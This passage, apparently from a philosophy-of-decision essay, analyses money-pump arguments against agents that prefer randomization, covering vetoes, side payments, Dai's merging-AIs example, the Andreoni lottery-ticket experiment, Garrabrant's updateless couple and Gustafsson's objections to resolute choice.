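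| There is a gap between the toss and its effect | The exploiter makes its second offer in this gap | Let the coin trigger the choice directly, or make the choice costly to undo |
| The exploiter can deliver every option it offers | It can't complete the trades otherwise, and an informed agent will ignore the threat | Toss only between options that no outsider can supply |
| The agent disregards the second offer (myopic pump) | An agent that takes the offer into account declines the toss | Ask what will happen after the coin lands |
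| The agent expects the later offer (fee pump) | With a fee of 0.05, it pays only if the chance of the offer is above about 56% | Demand evidence that the exploiter would follow through |
| The exploiter has no relevant information that the agent lacks (arguments about rationality only) | Otherwise ignorance may explain the loss | Point to what it was not told |
| No rival offers better terms | Rivals would bid the price of the ticket up towards $100 | Invite other bids before selling |

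## After the coin lands: who wants to reopen the choice, and who can

So far the composite agent has accepted or refused offers as if it were one person, but its two parties disagree about the exploiter's second offer. If the coin selects L, the second party gains from swapping L for a compromise of (0.31, 0.31), and the first party loses. The party that lost the toss therefore wants to reopen the choice, and the pump works only if the winner can't block the swap.

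### The same pump under different rules

In the pump from 0.49 to 0.31, both parties want the first trade because each holds 0.49 and expects 0.50 from the toss. What happens after the toss depends on how the pair makes decisions.

Suppose someone applies the geometric formula afresh to whatever the parties now hold, and acts on the answer. This could be a trustee, or a machine that the parties programmed with the formula and can no longer overrule. L is worth 0.30 and the compromise is worth 0.31, so the trustee accepts over the winner's objection, and both parties end up with 0.31. (If the loser could accept for both of them, the exploiter would do better still. It could bid 0.11 each, or $22 in all, for a ticket that pays $100.)

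Now suppose every swap needs both parties' consent. The winner refuses, and the exploiter has to pay out $100 on a ticket it sold for $98. To change the winner's mind, it would have to offer at least $90. The loser won't take less than $10, so the exploiter can't buy the ticket back for less than its payout.

No other series of offers would do better against this pair. When both must consent, each party accepts a trade only if it doesn't lower that party's own expected utility. The toss can't lower expected utility on average either, because a party's expected utility before the coin lands is the average of its expected utilities afterwards. So however many offers the exploiter makes, each party's expected utility, judged from the start, never falls below its initial level, and no series of trades can be certain to leave either party worse off.

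The veto also stops the other pumps. An exploiter can't sell another toss to a pair that holds L, because the first party would drop from 0.90 to an expected 0.45. In the fee pump, the exploiter charges for not offering R in exchange for L-minus. The first party would veto that swap, which would take it from 0.89 to 0.10, so neither party has reason to pay to prevent it. If a trustee decides about the swap instead, but the fee needs both parties' consent, the second party refuses to pay, because the swap guarantees it 0.90 and paying leaves it with an expected 0.445.

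Side payments stop the pump even if a trustee makes every decision. In the dollar version, the coin leaves the winner with $90 and the loser with $10. A trustee who can move money between them transfers $40 to the loser, so each has $50, worth 0.50. The exploiter's bid of 0.31 is worse than that, and it was attractive only because the trustee had no other way to make the two more equal.

If transfers are free, the preference for mixing also disappears. L followed by a payment of $40 is worth 0.50 to the group, the same as the toss, and so is R followed by a payment in the other direction.

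### What the veto costs

A pair that acts only by consent has no ranking between the toss and L, because the first party prefers L and the second prefers the toss. The pair therefore violates completeness, though it satisfies independence because each party does. The geometric evaluator instead keeps completeness and gives up independence.

The gaps in the ranking are large. We can plot every option as a point on a square, with one party's utility on each axis. The pair can compare L with an option only if that option is at least as good as L for both parties, or no better than L for either. Options of the first kind cover 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the square, and options of the second kind cover another 9%. The pair cannot rank L against the other 82%.

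Much then depends on what the pair already holds. Suppose it holds L and someone offers it (0.8, 0.8) for free. The first party would lose 0.1, so it blocks the offer with the same veto that blocks the exploiter, although the second party would gain 0.7. The geometric evaluator would accept, since the group's value would rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

Requiring both parties' consent may not determine which coin to toss. Suppose that each party will have 0.20 if they fail to agree. The second party would then reject L and the first would reject R, because those outcomes would leave them with 0.10. A coin with probability p of selecting L gives the first party 0.1 + 0.8p and the second 0.9 − 0.8p, so both get at least 0.20 when p is between 12.5% and 87.5%. The parties would accept any coin in that range over no agreement, but they disagree about which one to use. The geometric formula gives the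 fair coin.

The veto also has to mean that nothing changes until both parties agree. If the pair instead treated options it couldn't rank as interchangeable, an exploiter could swap its L for R and then its R for L-minus, because the pair can't rank R against either version of L. Each party would then be 0.01 worse off than at the start.

### Insurance between the parties

One objection to the coin is that it leaves somebody with the bad result. A couple tossing a coin over where to live could agree beforehand that whoever wins will compensate the other. According to the objection, both would then be better off than under the lottery alone, so the couple was wrong to want it.

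Whether both gain depends on how they feel about money. If each party's utility is proportional to its dollars, a sure $50 is exactly as good as an even chance of $90 or $10, and insurance neither helps nor harms them in advance. Suppose instead that utility is the square root of dollars, so that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. The toss is then worth

½√90 + ½√10 ≈ ½ × 9.49 + ½ × 3.16 ≈ 6.32 ≈ √40,

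the same as a sure $40. Insurance gives each party $50, so both are better off by the equivalent of $10. They have to sign the contract before the toss, because afterwards the winner has nothing to gain from it.

Defenders of the coin can accept all this where the parties can easily compensate each other. If the parties can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should pick the option with the largest total utility and then compensate whoever does worse. The case for the coin is meant for decisions where this is impossible. For example, a couple choosing a city for the rest of their lives may find that no payment makes up for living in the wrong one.

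Most real cases lie between perfect compensation and none. Suppose that for each dollar the winner gives up, the loser gets the benefit of only k dollars. A trustee who applies the geometric formula after the coin selects L transfers money until the product of the two utilities is as large as possible. If k is above 1/9, the transfer raises the group's value to (0.9k + 0.1) / (2√k). Otherwise the trustee transfers nothing.

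| Loser's benefit per dollar given up | Utilities after the trustee's transfer | Group's value after the transfer | Each party's average over both results of the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $0.50 | (0.55, 0.275) | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| $0.25 | (0.65, 0.16) | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| $0.11 or less | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Side payments rule out any profit on a ticket the exploiter sold for $98 only if the loser receives at least 95 cents of every dollar paid. If the loser receives 50 cents, the exploiter has to bid a little more than 0.39 for each party instead of a little more than 0.30. A bid of 0.40 for each costs it $80, leaving a profit of $18.

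The last column shows a loss that occurs without an exploiter. The trustee takes $35 from the winner, but the loser benefits from only 50 cents of each dollar taken. Before the coin lands, each party can expect 0.41 with this transfer and 0.50 without it. Both would therefore vote in advance to forbid the transfer that the trustee will later want to make.

### Two AIs that can agree only on a coin

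Compensation fails entirely for some agents. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list post, Dai (2008) considered two AI systems that want to cooperate and compared them to two companies in the same position. The AIs can trade, or merge by creating a third AI. Dai suggested that the third AI could maximize a weighted sum of the two original utility functions and take over both parties' assets.

Two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gave a case in which this doesn't work. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and both fail if they fight a destructive war or split the universe equally. The winner can't compensate the loser, because a share below 60% is worth nothing to either.

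Suppose a successor that adds up the two utilities would have a 51% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 49% chance if it pursued staples. It would put everything into paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. As Dai points out, the AI with the lower chance would agree only if the merger gave its goal close to a 50% chance. The successor would therefore have to prefer an even chance of the two results to either result for certain, and no expected-utility maximizer does. Dai concluded that we shouldn't expect AIs to be rational in the standard sense, and that rationality needs a broader definition.

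The parties could weight the sum so that the successor was exactly indifferent between the goals, and have it break the tie with a coin. But then the smallest advantage on either side would settle its choice, so anyone could tip it towards one goal by offering it something trivial.

A successor that used geometric evaluation would want the coin, but it would also be very easy to exploit. Suppose for simplicity that the successor is sure to achieve whichever goal it pursues. Paperclips for certain gives utilities of (1, 0), so its geometric value is √(1 × 0) = 0. Staples for certain is also worth 0, and an even chance of the two is worth 0.5. If the coin selects paperclips and the successor then re-evaluates its position, it values that position at 0. It will swap certain success for a lottery with a 1% chance of each goal and a 98% chance of neither, because that lottery is worth 0.01. The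 paperclip AI would have vetoed the swap, but it lost its veto when it gave up its assets in the merger.

One reply is that the AIs should toss the coin before they build anything. They hand over their resources, toss a coin that both trust, and then build a successor that has only the winner's goal. Each AI expects 0.5 from this, the same as from the geometric successor, but the resulting AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If it wants paperclips, it has no interest in staples and gains nothing from another toss, so a later exploiter has nothing to sell it. No one is left after the toss who would want to reopen the choice, because the preference for an even chance was part of the two AIs' agreement and not of the successor's goal.

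The coin can be biased, since the odds each AI will accept depend on what it expects without a merger. Dai's figure of about 50% fits AIs of roughly equal strength. If a war would give the paperclip AI a 30% chance of success and the staple AI a 50% chance, with a 20% chance that both fail, both would accept any coin that gives paperclips a 30% to 50% chance of winning.

The AIs also have to give up control of their resources before they know the result of the toss. If they toss first and hand over their resources afterwards, the loser has every reason to back out, because it now expects nothing from the deal.

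Even when it works, tossing first gives one side permanent priority. This is a serious drawback if the parties can't foresee every option that will come up. In the example of L and R, suppose the parties have built a successor that has only the first party's goal and now holds L. Someone offers it (0.9, 0.9). Two parties with vetoes would accept, because the first loses nothing and the second gains 0.8. The successor is indifferent, and would turn the offer down if accepting it cost the first party a penny. The second party had a fair chance in the toss, but after losing it has no say, even when respecting its interests would barely hurt the first party.

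Dai also describes a case where tossing a coin first would leave one of two promising guesses untried. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and trying one combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess, with an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, for an expected value of only 1.35, so it would try neither. If they toss a coin and build a successor with the winner's beliefs, it tries only the winner's guess, because it gives the loser's at most a 10% chance.

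The two AIs would not need a coin if a good compromise were available. Suppose the parties choosing between L and R could also have (0.6, 0.6). Each would prefer it to the 0.5 expected from a fair toss, and a successor that added up their utilities would choose it, because it totals 1.2 while L and R each total 1.0. The coin is useful when every compromise gives the parties less than the toss does, as with the AIs' 60% thresholds.

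### What people do when they can revise

It is hard to tell from someone's use of a coin whether they prefer mixing. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizable fraction of people randomized in every kind of question, even where one option stochastically dominated the others. An intervention reduced this behaviour in some of them, and most preference-based models could not explain the results. An exploiter learns more by watching what people do after part of the uncertainty is resolved.

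*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports such an experiment, with 702 participants at a university laboratory in San Diego. A participant helps divide 20 lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, and the family holding the winning ticket receives $10. A computer has already assigned ten of the tickets, often unevenly, and the participant assigns the other ten. In some rounds, the participant then learns whether the winning ticket is among the computer's ten or their own. If it is one of their own, they may divide those ten tickets again before finding out which one won.

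Say the computer gave all ten of its tickets to family A. Most people give their own ten to family B, so that each family has a 50% chance. They then learn that the winning ticket is one of theirs, which means B will win unless they move some tickets. Most people now take back half of B's tickets and give them to A. Over the whole procedure, this gives A a 75% chance of the prize, with 50% coming from the computer's tickets and 25% from the participant's.

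The 71 participants who had previously only divided tickets in advance revised 68.3% of the choices they could revise, and 71.1% of those revisions were to an equal split. Across the four main groups (239 people), the most common pattern, found in 44.3% of cases, was to equalize the families' overall chances at first and then split the remaining tickets equally. Participants equalized the overall chances and then left them unchanged in only 17.2% of cases. People who had already faced both kinds of decision were about as likely to revise as people who hadn't.

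A geometric evaluator that starts afresh would do the same. If winning has utility 1 for a family and losing 0, the evaluator values a division at √(p(1 − p)), where p is A's chance of the prize. At the start, giving B all ten tickets is worth 0.5, while splitting them equally is worth about 0.43 because it gives A a 75% chance. After the news, leaving B with all ten live tickets is worth 0, and splitting them equally is worth 0.5.

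In one version, keeping the revised division reduced the families' prize, while going back to the original preserved it in full. When the reduction was ten cents, participants kept the revised division 56% of the time. Those who kept it spent ten cents on chances they could have had for free by splitting their tickets equally at the start. This looks like a small money pump, though the participants didn't know about the later offer when they first divided the tickets, and the ten cents wasn't theirs.

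Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people regard their revisions as a mistake to guard against. They had another 72 people complete four rounds in which they could revise their choices, then let them give up that opportunity for the next four rounds, keep it, or say that they didn't care. Participants gave it up 40.6% of the time and kept it 30.2% of the time. Revisions fell from 65.3% of choices to 36.8%.

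The fee pump depends on an agent that would pay to stop its later self from swapping, but many of the people most likely to revise their choices wanted to keep the opportunity. Those who had twice moved from equal overall chances to an equal split gave it up only 17% of the time and kept it more than half the time. Those who had never revised in the earlier rounds gave it up more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same answer twice. When people kept the opportunity, they revised 85.4% of their choices.

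Another 46 people had to say in advance how they would divide their tickets if the winning one turned out to be among them. A geometric evaluator planning in advance would repeat its original division, since 0.5 is more than 0.43. These participants planned an equal split 57% of the time and a division that equalized the overall chances 16% of the time. Other participants' final choices after getting the news were similar, so the news itself doesn't seem to cause the change for most people.

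Andreoni and colleagues think most participants followed a simple rule of treating the families equally whenever chance has made them unequal. At the start, people apply the rule to all 20 tickets. When they consider the case where their own ten contain the winner, they apply it to those ten. In a survey afterwards, several participants explained the revision with answers such as "same as before", and none mentioned any tension between the two decisions. These people will accept a swap after the draw, as the myopic pump requires, but the fee pump is less effective against them because they planned to make that swap all along.

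The families had no say, so these results correspond to the trustee's position. A participant who takes half of family B's tickets never hears B object and doesn't have to live with either family afterwards, whereas the mother who refuses to toss again has to face both her children. Her method is to equalize the chances once and then abide by the draw. In the experiment, this came second, far behind starting afresh.

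## Trying the pump on an agent that keeps to its plan

Both main pumps work only against an agent that, once the coin has landed, ignores what might have happened. A resolute agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start, so it turns down the exploiter's later offer. Its defenders still have to explain why it is reasonable to refuse an offer that now looks like an improvement.

### Atlanta, Boston or California

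Scott Garrabrant, a critic of the independence axiom whom *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, tells a story about a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But they think there is an 80% chance that Bob will get an offer next week for a job he wants very much in California, which Alice likes about as much as Boston. If the offer comes, they will go, but they have to decide where to live if it doesn't.

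The only number in Garrabrant's story is the 80%, so the utilities below are illustrative. They fit the story under geometric evaluation.

| City or policy | Alice | Bob | Value to the couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.346 |
| Boston | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.387 |
| California | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.548 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.550 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.520 |

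For example, Bob's expected utility from the policy with Atlanta as the fallback is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

Both policies give the same chance of California and differ only in whether the fallback is Atlanta or Boston, so independence requires the couple to rank the policies as they rank those two cities. But the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, while preferring the policy with Atlanta as the fallback. Bob can already expect a lot from the chance of California, so the couple gives Alice her choice in the remaining 20% of cases. With these utilities, the couple prefers Atlanta as the fallback whenever the chance of an offer is above 12.5% and below 100%.

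The couple also prefers mixing. It values California for certain at 0.548, slightly less than it values an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Atlanta.

### The attempted sale

An exploiter lets the couple choose either policy for free, and the couple chooses Atlanta as the fallback. When the job offer does not come, the exploiter offers to replace Atlanta with Boston for 0.01 from each party.

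A couple that evaluates its position afresh compares Atlanta, worth 0.346, with Boston minus the fee, which gives Alice 0.29 and Bob 0.49 and is worth 0.377. The couple therefore pays for Boston. Its policy is now "California if possible, otherwise Boston for a fee", which is worth about 0.517 when evaluated from the start. It could have had the same policy without the fee, worth 0.520, or kept its original policy, worth 0.550.

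The exploiter collects only if the job falls through. To collect in every case, it can start with a couple that already has Boston as its fallback and charge each party 0.01 in advance for changing it to Atlanta. The couple accepts, since the policy with Atlanta is still worth 0.539 after the fee. If the job falls through, the exploiter sells Boston back for another 0.01. The couple ends up with its original policy, and each party has lost 0.01 if the offer came and 0.02 if it didn't. (A couple that foresees all this would pay in advance to be spared the second sale, as in the pump for agents that look ahead.)

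Garrabrant's couple refuses to buy Boston. It still counts the possibility that Bob went to California, even though that has been ruled out, so it compares whole policies and finds that buying would lower the value of its policy from 0.550 to 0.517. It would agree to move to Boston only if each party received at least about 0.13.

No other series of offers can pump a couple that reasons like this. It accepts an offer only if doing so raises the value of its policy as judged from the start, so that value never falls. Its original policy minus a fee has a lower value, so the couple can't end up with it. This holds even if the offers are a surprise, as long as the couple judges each one from the same starting point.

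*On The Independence Axiom* draws the same contrast in a note added after publication. The note concedes that agents who merely predict their later choices can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, and it claims immunity only for resolute agents.

### Possibilities that did not happen

Garrabrant calls the couple updateless. An updateless agent learns from what it observes, so the couple knows that it isn't moving to California. But the agent still chooses the action that belongs to the best overall policy, judged across all the possibilities, including those its observations have ruled out.

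In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Garrabrant argues that every argument he knows for maximizing expected utility assumes that an agent, after observing how something turned out, stops caring about the possibilities in which it turned out differently. If he is right, the exploiter's offer after the failed job application works only on an agent that no longer cares about the possibility in which the application succeeded.

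An updateless agent doesn't need to have made a plan. In a variation on the story, the couple gets the job offer and decides to move to California without ever discussing Atlanta or Boston. The employer then withdraws the offer because the money for the job disappeared overnight. A resolute agent in the ordinary sense would have no plan to keep, but an updateless couple can still ask which fallback it would have chosen if it had thought about the question beforehand. It would have chosen Atlanta, so it goes there.

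But the couple does need a starting point, and its choice can depend on which one it uses. Suppose that a year earlier Alice had a 50% chance of a job in Paris, which she didn't get. The job would have given her a utility of 1.0 and Bob 0.1. If the couple counts that possibility too, the best fallback is Boston, because the couple's whole policy is worth 0.570 with Boston and 0.565 with Atlanta. Bob's good prospects in California no longer outweigh the good prospects Alice had in Paris.

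The updateless defence therefore needs a rule for how far back to set the starting point. If the couple chooses a new starting point whenever it gets bad news, it will buy Boston after all. Any fixed starting point protects it from the exploiter, so we need another way to decide which one is fair to Alice and Bob.

### Can a utility function over facts represent the couple?

One objection is that the couple never needed to break the independence axiom. Perhaps they care about more than which city they live in, and living in Atlanta after a failed job application is a different outcome from living in Atlanta when there was no job to apply for. An ordinary utility function could then represent their preferences, such as one that assigns 1 to California with an offer, 0.3 to Atlanta without an offer and 0.2 to Boston without an offer.

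This function gives the right answers in the original story. The policy with Atlanta as the fallback has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the policy with Boston. After the job falls through, Atlanta still has a higher utility than Boston, so the couple refuses to pay for Boston. An expected-utility maximizer would do the same, and this choice doesn't require anyone to care about California once it is no longer an option.

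The function fails if we change the chance of the offer. At 10%, the couple prefers the policy with Boston as the fallback, by 0.406 to 0.399. But the function still selects Atlanta, because it ranks Atlanta above Boston whenever no offer comes. It takes into account that no offer came, which is the same fact at 10% and at 80%, but the couple's choice also depends on how likely the offer was.

A coin toss creates a more general problem. Suppose there was never a job in California, and the couple can toss a fair coin between Atlanta and Boston. The toss gives Alice an expected 0.45 and Bob 0.35, so it is worth 0.397, more than either city. The couple doesn't care which city goes with heads.

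Now let the utility function depend on the city and on how the coin lands. Write u(A, H) for the utility of Atlanta when the coin lands heads, and so on. The two ways of assigning the cities have these expected utilities:

Atlanta on heads: ½u(A, H) + ½u(B, T)

Boston on heads: ½u(B, H) + ½u(A, T)

Together, they contain the same four terms as Atlanta whatever the coin does and Boston whatever the coin does:

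Atlanta: ½u(A, H) + ½u(A, T)

Boston: ½u(B, H) + ½u(B, T)

So the two tosses have the same total expected utility as the two cities. Since the couple is indifferent between the tosses, each toss must be worth the average of the two cities, which can't exceed both. Therefore no utility function over cities and coin results can represent a couple that prefers the toss to either city and doesn't mind which side of the coin goes with which city. The same argument applies to the composite agent choosing between L and R.

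The utility function has to include more than the facts about what happened. It could distinguish "Atlanta, after Bob had an 80% chance of California" from "Atlanta, after Bob had a 10% chance". An ordinary utility function can represent the couple's choices if outcomes are described in this much detail. But, as noted earlier, an axiom about outcomes this detailed may rule nothing out. *On The Independence Axiom* adds that people who apply independence to actual choices have in mind outcomes such as money or years of life.

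Still, the repaired function draws attention to the chances that Alice and Bob had. If having those chances is good for Alice and Bob, the couple has an ordinary reason to care about the chances.

### A chance as a benefit

Bradley and Stefánsson defend keeping to the result of a coin toss on these grounds. In their harder case, described earlier, the decision maker can either give a whole good to one person, R, or toss a coin between two others, B and G, and give the winner 0.95 of the good.

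Giving the good to R produces more of it than tossing the coin, whichever way the coin lands. But if a chance q of the whole good is again worth √q to a person, the toss is worth 2 × √½ × 0.95, or about 1.34, and giving the good to R is worth only 1. She would accept any loss below about 29% of the good in order to toss the coin.

The coin lands heads, which selects B. Bradley and Stefánsson think she will honour the toss, because the chances benefited both B and G, and giving the good to R would destroy that benefit. Switching to R might still seem reasonable, since a coin that has landed can no longer treat anyone fairly, but if she foresaw that she would switch, she would never toss. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people use coins to treat one another fairly all the time, although they could ignore the result. Rabinowicz calls the kind of choice she makes in honouring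 the toss "wise". She looks ahead, as a sophisticated agent does, and foresees that she will have good reason to keep to her plan.

Giving the good to R could destroy a benefit that G received before the coin landed, because a toss gives people a chance only if the decision maker will honour the result. If she would ignore heads but honour tails, G had a half-chance and B had none.

She could also plan from the start to give the good to R on heads and to G on tails. This plan spreads the chances between two people as evenly as tossing between B and G, and R receives the full amount on heads, so a decision maker who cares only about chances and amounts would prefer it. But on tails she would have to give the good to G when she could give R slightly more, so she would still need a reason to keep to her plan.

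The same view of chances explains why the decision maker shouldn't toss again. Suppose she tosses again after heads but would have accepted tails. B then wins only if both tosses favour B, so B's overall chance is one quarter and G's is three quarters. As Bradley and Stefánsson put it, she would be treating G more favourably than B, and the second toss would spoil the fair chances she gave them at the start.

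She could avoid the unfairness by tossing again after tails too. The overall chances would then be equal, as they already were with one toss, so the second toss would achieve nothing. The composite agent reaches the same conclusions if it judges the plans before the first toss. Tossing again only when the coin selects L reduces the chance of L to 25%, and the value falls from 0.50 to 0.46. Always tossing twice leaves the value at 0.50, minus the price of the second toss.

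Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation, which they think is compatible with theirs. Once the coin lands heads, the good belongs to B, so G no longer has a claim to it. This explanation would protect B even if chances had no value of their own, but it applies only when the toss transfers something that a person can own.

Their view also fits the couple. If the couple is disposed to move to Boston when the job falls through, Bob still has his 80% chance of California, but Alice never had a 20% chance of Atlanta. That chance made the policy fair to her, and keeping to Atlanta preserves it.

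Bradley and Stefánsson do not defend every violation of independence in this way. An agent with the Allais preferences wants to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing, or the regret of having given up a sure prize. If a sure prize is available after a chance event, taking it still avoids both, whatever might have happened earlier. They therefore advise this agent to plan on taking the sure prize whenever the choice will come after the chance event, even if it would choose differently in a single choice between the corresponding lotteries. They think keeping to an earlier plan makes sense when the plan conferred a lasting benefit.

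### Acting against a present preference

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson objects that a resolute agent may have to choose against the preferences it has at the time of choice. He argues that an agent's preferences over outcomes and prospects should already capture everything it cares about, so if it prefers, all things considered, to depart from its plan, following the plan is irrational.

Some defenders of resolute choice reply that keeping the plan is better than never having adopted it. The philosopher David Gauthier argued along these lines. The couple gets a policy worth 0.550 by adopting a plan it will carry out, and would get at most 0.520 without such a plan.

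Gustafsson answers that this comparison matters only while the agent is deciding whether to adopt the plan. After the job falls through, the couple can keep Atlanta or buy Boston, but it can no longer choose whether to have a plan. If it really prefers Boston at that point, the plan's success in other cases gives it no reason to keep Atlanta.

This answer is convincing against a couple that prefers Boston and refuses it through willpower. But Garrabrant's couple can deny that it prefers Boston. It values Atlanta at 0.346 and Boston at 0.387 only when it considers nothing else. Here it is choosing between two policies that also include the chance of California, and it prefers the policy with Atlanta both before and after the news. It never acts against its preferences, and it hasn't changed them to escape the pump.

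*On The Independence Axiom* gives a similar reply in the discussion below the post, using the example of an investor who wants the highest long-run growth rate of wealth. The investor's preference concerns the whole course of events and stays the same throughout, so no later preference conflicts with the plan. One reader points out that this doesn't yet show much, since an agent that satisfies independence also keeps to its plans. A defender needs a case like the couple's, in which the agent keeps to its plan even though it would depart from it if it evaluated its options afresh.

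Bradley and Stefánsson's decision maker has the simpler reply that she prefers to give the good to B when the moment comes, because B and G have benefited from the toss and she doesn't want to undo that. She would be acting against her preference only if she cared about nothing but the amount of the good.

### Caring about a plan for its own sake

In both replies, the agent cares about something beyond what can still happen. Both therefore face Gustafsson's other objection, that it is irrational to care about having followed a plan for its own sake, because the reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

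He adds that once we leave the plan out, the agent wanted to make the other choice all along. This is true in his example of cyclic preferences, where the agent prefers C to A both when it adopts the plan to keep A and when it later has to choose between them. But it isn't true of the couple, because before the news they wanted to go to Atlanta if the job fell through, and they can defend that choice without mentioning any plan.

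The updateless couple can therefore reply that it doesn't value plans for their own sake. In the variation where the employer withdraws the job, it had no plan for that case and still goes to Atlanta. It cares about how well its policy treats Alice and Bob across all the possibilities, including those that didn't happen. Gustafsson could again ask why the utility Bob would have had in California should count in favour of Alice now, since Bob isn't there.

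If the couple answers that the choice is fair because Bob had his chance, Gustafsson will include that chance in the outcomes, as he does for the mother with the treat, and the couple will no longer violate independence. To defend violating independence, the couple has to say that outcomes include only where people live and that the unrealized possibilities still matter to its choice. Garrabrant accepts this position, which Gustafsson rejects.

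The objection has less force against Bradley and Stefánsson's decision maker. She honours the toss for the sake of B and G, and the plan matters only because it gave each of them a chance. But this defence depends on the claim that a chance benefits even the person who loses. Someone who thinks G got nothing from the toss will say that the decision maker has given up 0.05 of the good for no one's sake.

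Their defence also depends on there being people who can benefit from chances. Garrabrant thinks a single person can reasonably treat their different kinds of preferences the way the couple treats Alice and Bob. But it isn't obvious that a person torn between a quiet life and a demanding career owes the wish for quiet a fair chance.

The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = √p has even less justification for keeping to its plan. It can escape its pump by refusing to sell the gamble that the toss selects, since planning to keep the gamble was worth about $1.14 at the start and planning to sell it only about $1.01. But no one else had a stake in the toss, so the agent can't say that selling would be unfair to anyone. Its only reason to refuse is that the gamble was part of a lottery it preferred as a whole.

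## Judging whether the loss is real

An agent can end a series of trades worse off in several senses, and a critic who shows a loss in one sense has not shown a loss in the others. The two parties who each gave up 0.49 and finished with 0.31 lost in every sense. It is harder to say whether the couple who paid to switch from Atlanta to Boston lost, because Bob prefers the result.

### Four standards of loss

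Let a state be a full account of how every coin and other chance event turns out. An agent may then have lost in any of these senses, from the most demanding to the least:

1. In every state, it ends with less than it held at the start, and it could have kept what it held just by refusing the first offer.
2. In every state, it ends with less than some other plan would have given it, though that plan takes more than one refusal.
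3. Its chances are worse. It may do better than under another plan in some states, but if we ignore which state produces which result, each of its possible results is worse than an equally likely result of the other plan.
4. It ends with a prospect that it ranked lower at the start, and nothing else is wrong with that prospect.

For a composite agent, "less" means less for each party. Only the last standard therefore depends on the formula that combines the parties.

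| What the agent does | What it could have had | How the result is worse | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades 0.49 for a toss, then trades the result for 0.31 | The 0.49 it held | Less in every state than it held | Each party, by 0.18 |
| Pays 0.05 to protect its toss between L-minus and R | The same toss for free, by refusing both the fee and the swap | Less in every state than another plan gives | Each party, by 0.05 |
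| Chooses Atlanta as the fallback, then pays 0.01 for Boston when the job falls through | Boston as the fallback from the start, for free | Less than another plan gives if the job falls through, and the same if it doesn't | Alice and Bob, by 0.01 each if the job falls through |
| Holds L and buys two tosses at 0.05 each | One toss | Worse chances | Each party, by 0.05 on average |
| Holds a toss between L-minus and R, then swaps L-minus for R for free | The toss | Lower only by the agent's ranking at the start, 0.300 against 0.495 | The composite agent and the first party, while the second party gains |

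In the first four rows, the composite agent also loses by its own starting ranking, but we don't need that ranking to find a loss.

Whether the couple has lost depends on what the result is compared with. Compared with the Atlanta policy they actually held, they don't both lose, because buying Boston lowers Alice's expected utility from 0.36 to 0.298 but raises Bob's from 0.84 to 0.898. Bob has a complaint only because he could have had Boston as the fallback without the fee. If the couple pays for Atlanta in advance and then pays again to return to Boston, both end with less in every state than they held, which meets the most demanding standard for a real loss.

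Buying two tosses is not worse in every state than buying one, because the loser of the first toss may win the second. But if the exploiter would sell the second toss even to an agent that had refused the first, the agent could skip the first toss and let the second determine the outcome for a single fee. Compared with that plan, buying both tosses leaves each party 0.05 worse off in every state.

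The fee pump also raises the question of whether the agent could have kept its toss for free. When it decides whether to pay the fee, it cannot make its later self refuse R, so some philosophers say that the better plan was never available. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that only the agent's own preferences stand in the way, and the argument is meant to test those preferences. Paying may well be rational for an agent with such preferences, but Gustafsson criticizes the preferences themselves.

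### When everyone expects less

Another kind of loss falls between worse chances and a lower ranking by the agent's own formula. Each party may expect less at the start, although neither faces plainly worse chances. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that a family of moral rules, including geometric evaluation, leads to this result.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The usual formula applies a function to each person's well-being and adds up the results. The function is strictly increasing, so more well-being always raises the total, and strictly concave, so each further unit a person gains adds less than the one before.

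When there is risk, the order of the steps matters. Ex-post prioritarianism applies f to the well-being in each possible outcome and then takes the expectation. Ex-ante prioritarianism takes each person's expected well-being first and then applies f.

Taking the logarithm of the geometric formula gives

ln √(EU₁ × EU₂) = ½ ln EU₁ + ½ ln EU₂.

The logarithm is strictly increasing, so taking it leaves the ranking of prospects unchanged. It is also strictly concave, so raising a party's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to its logarithm, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. Geometric evaluation is therefore ex-ante prioritarianism with the logarithm as f, if we treat each party's utility as its well-being.

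Philosophers have favoured the ex-ante rule because the ex-post rule can make everyone's expectations worse. With the logarithm, the ex-post rule scores the toss between L and R at ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 ≈ −2.41 and a compromise of 0.31 each at 2 ln 0.31 ≈ −2.34. The compromise therefore ranks higher, although each party expects 0.50 from the toss. The ex-ante rule scores the toss at 2 ln 0.50 ≈ −1.39, which ranks it above the compromise.

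Gustafsson puts the chance event before the choice. With our numbers, a fair coin first selects L or R, and the agent then either keeps the selected option or takes 0.31 for each party. No one charges a fee. There are four plans:

| Plan | First party's expected utility | Second party's expected utility | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever the coin selects | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
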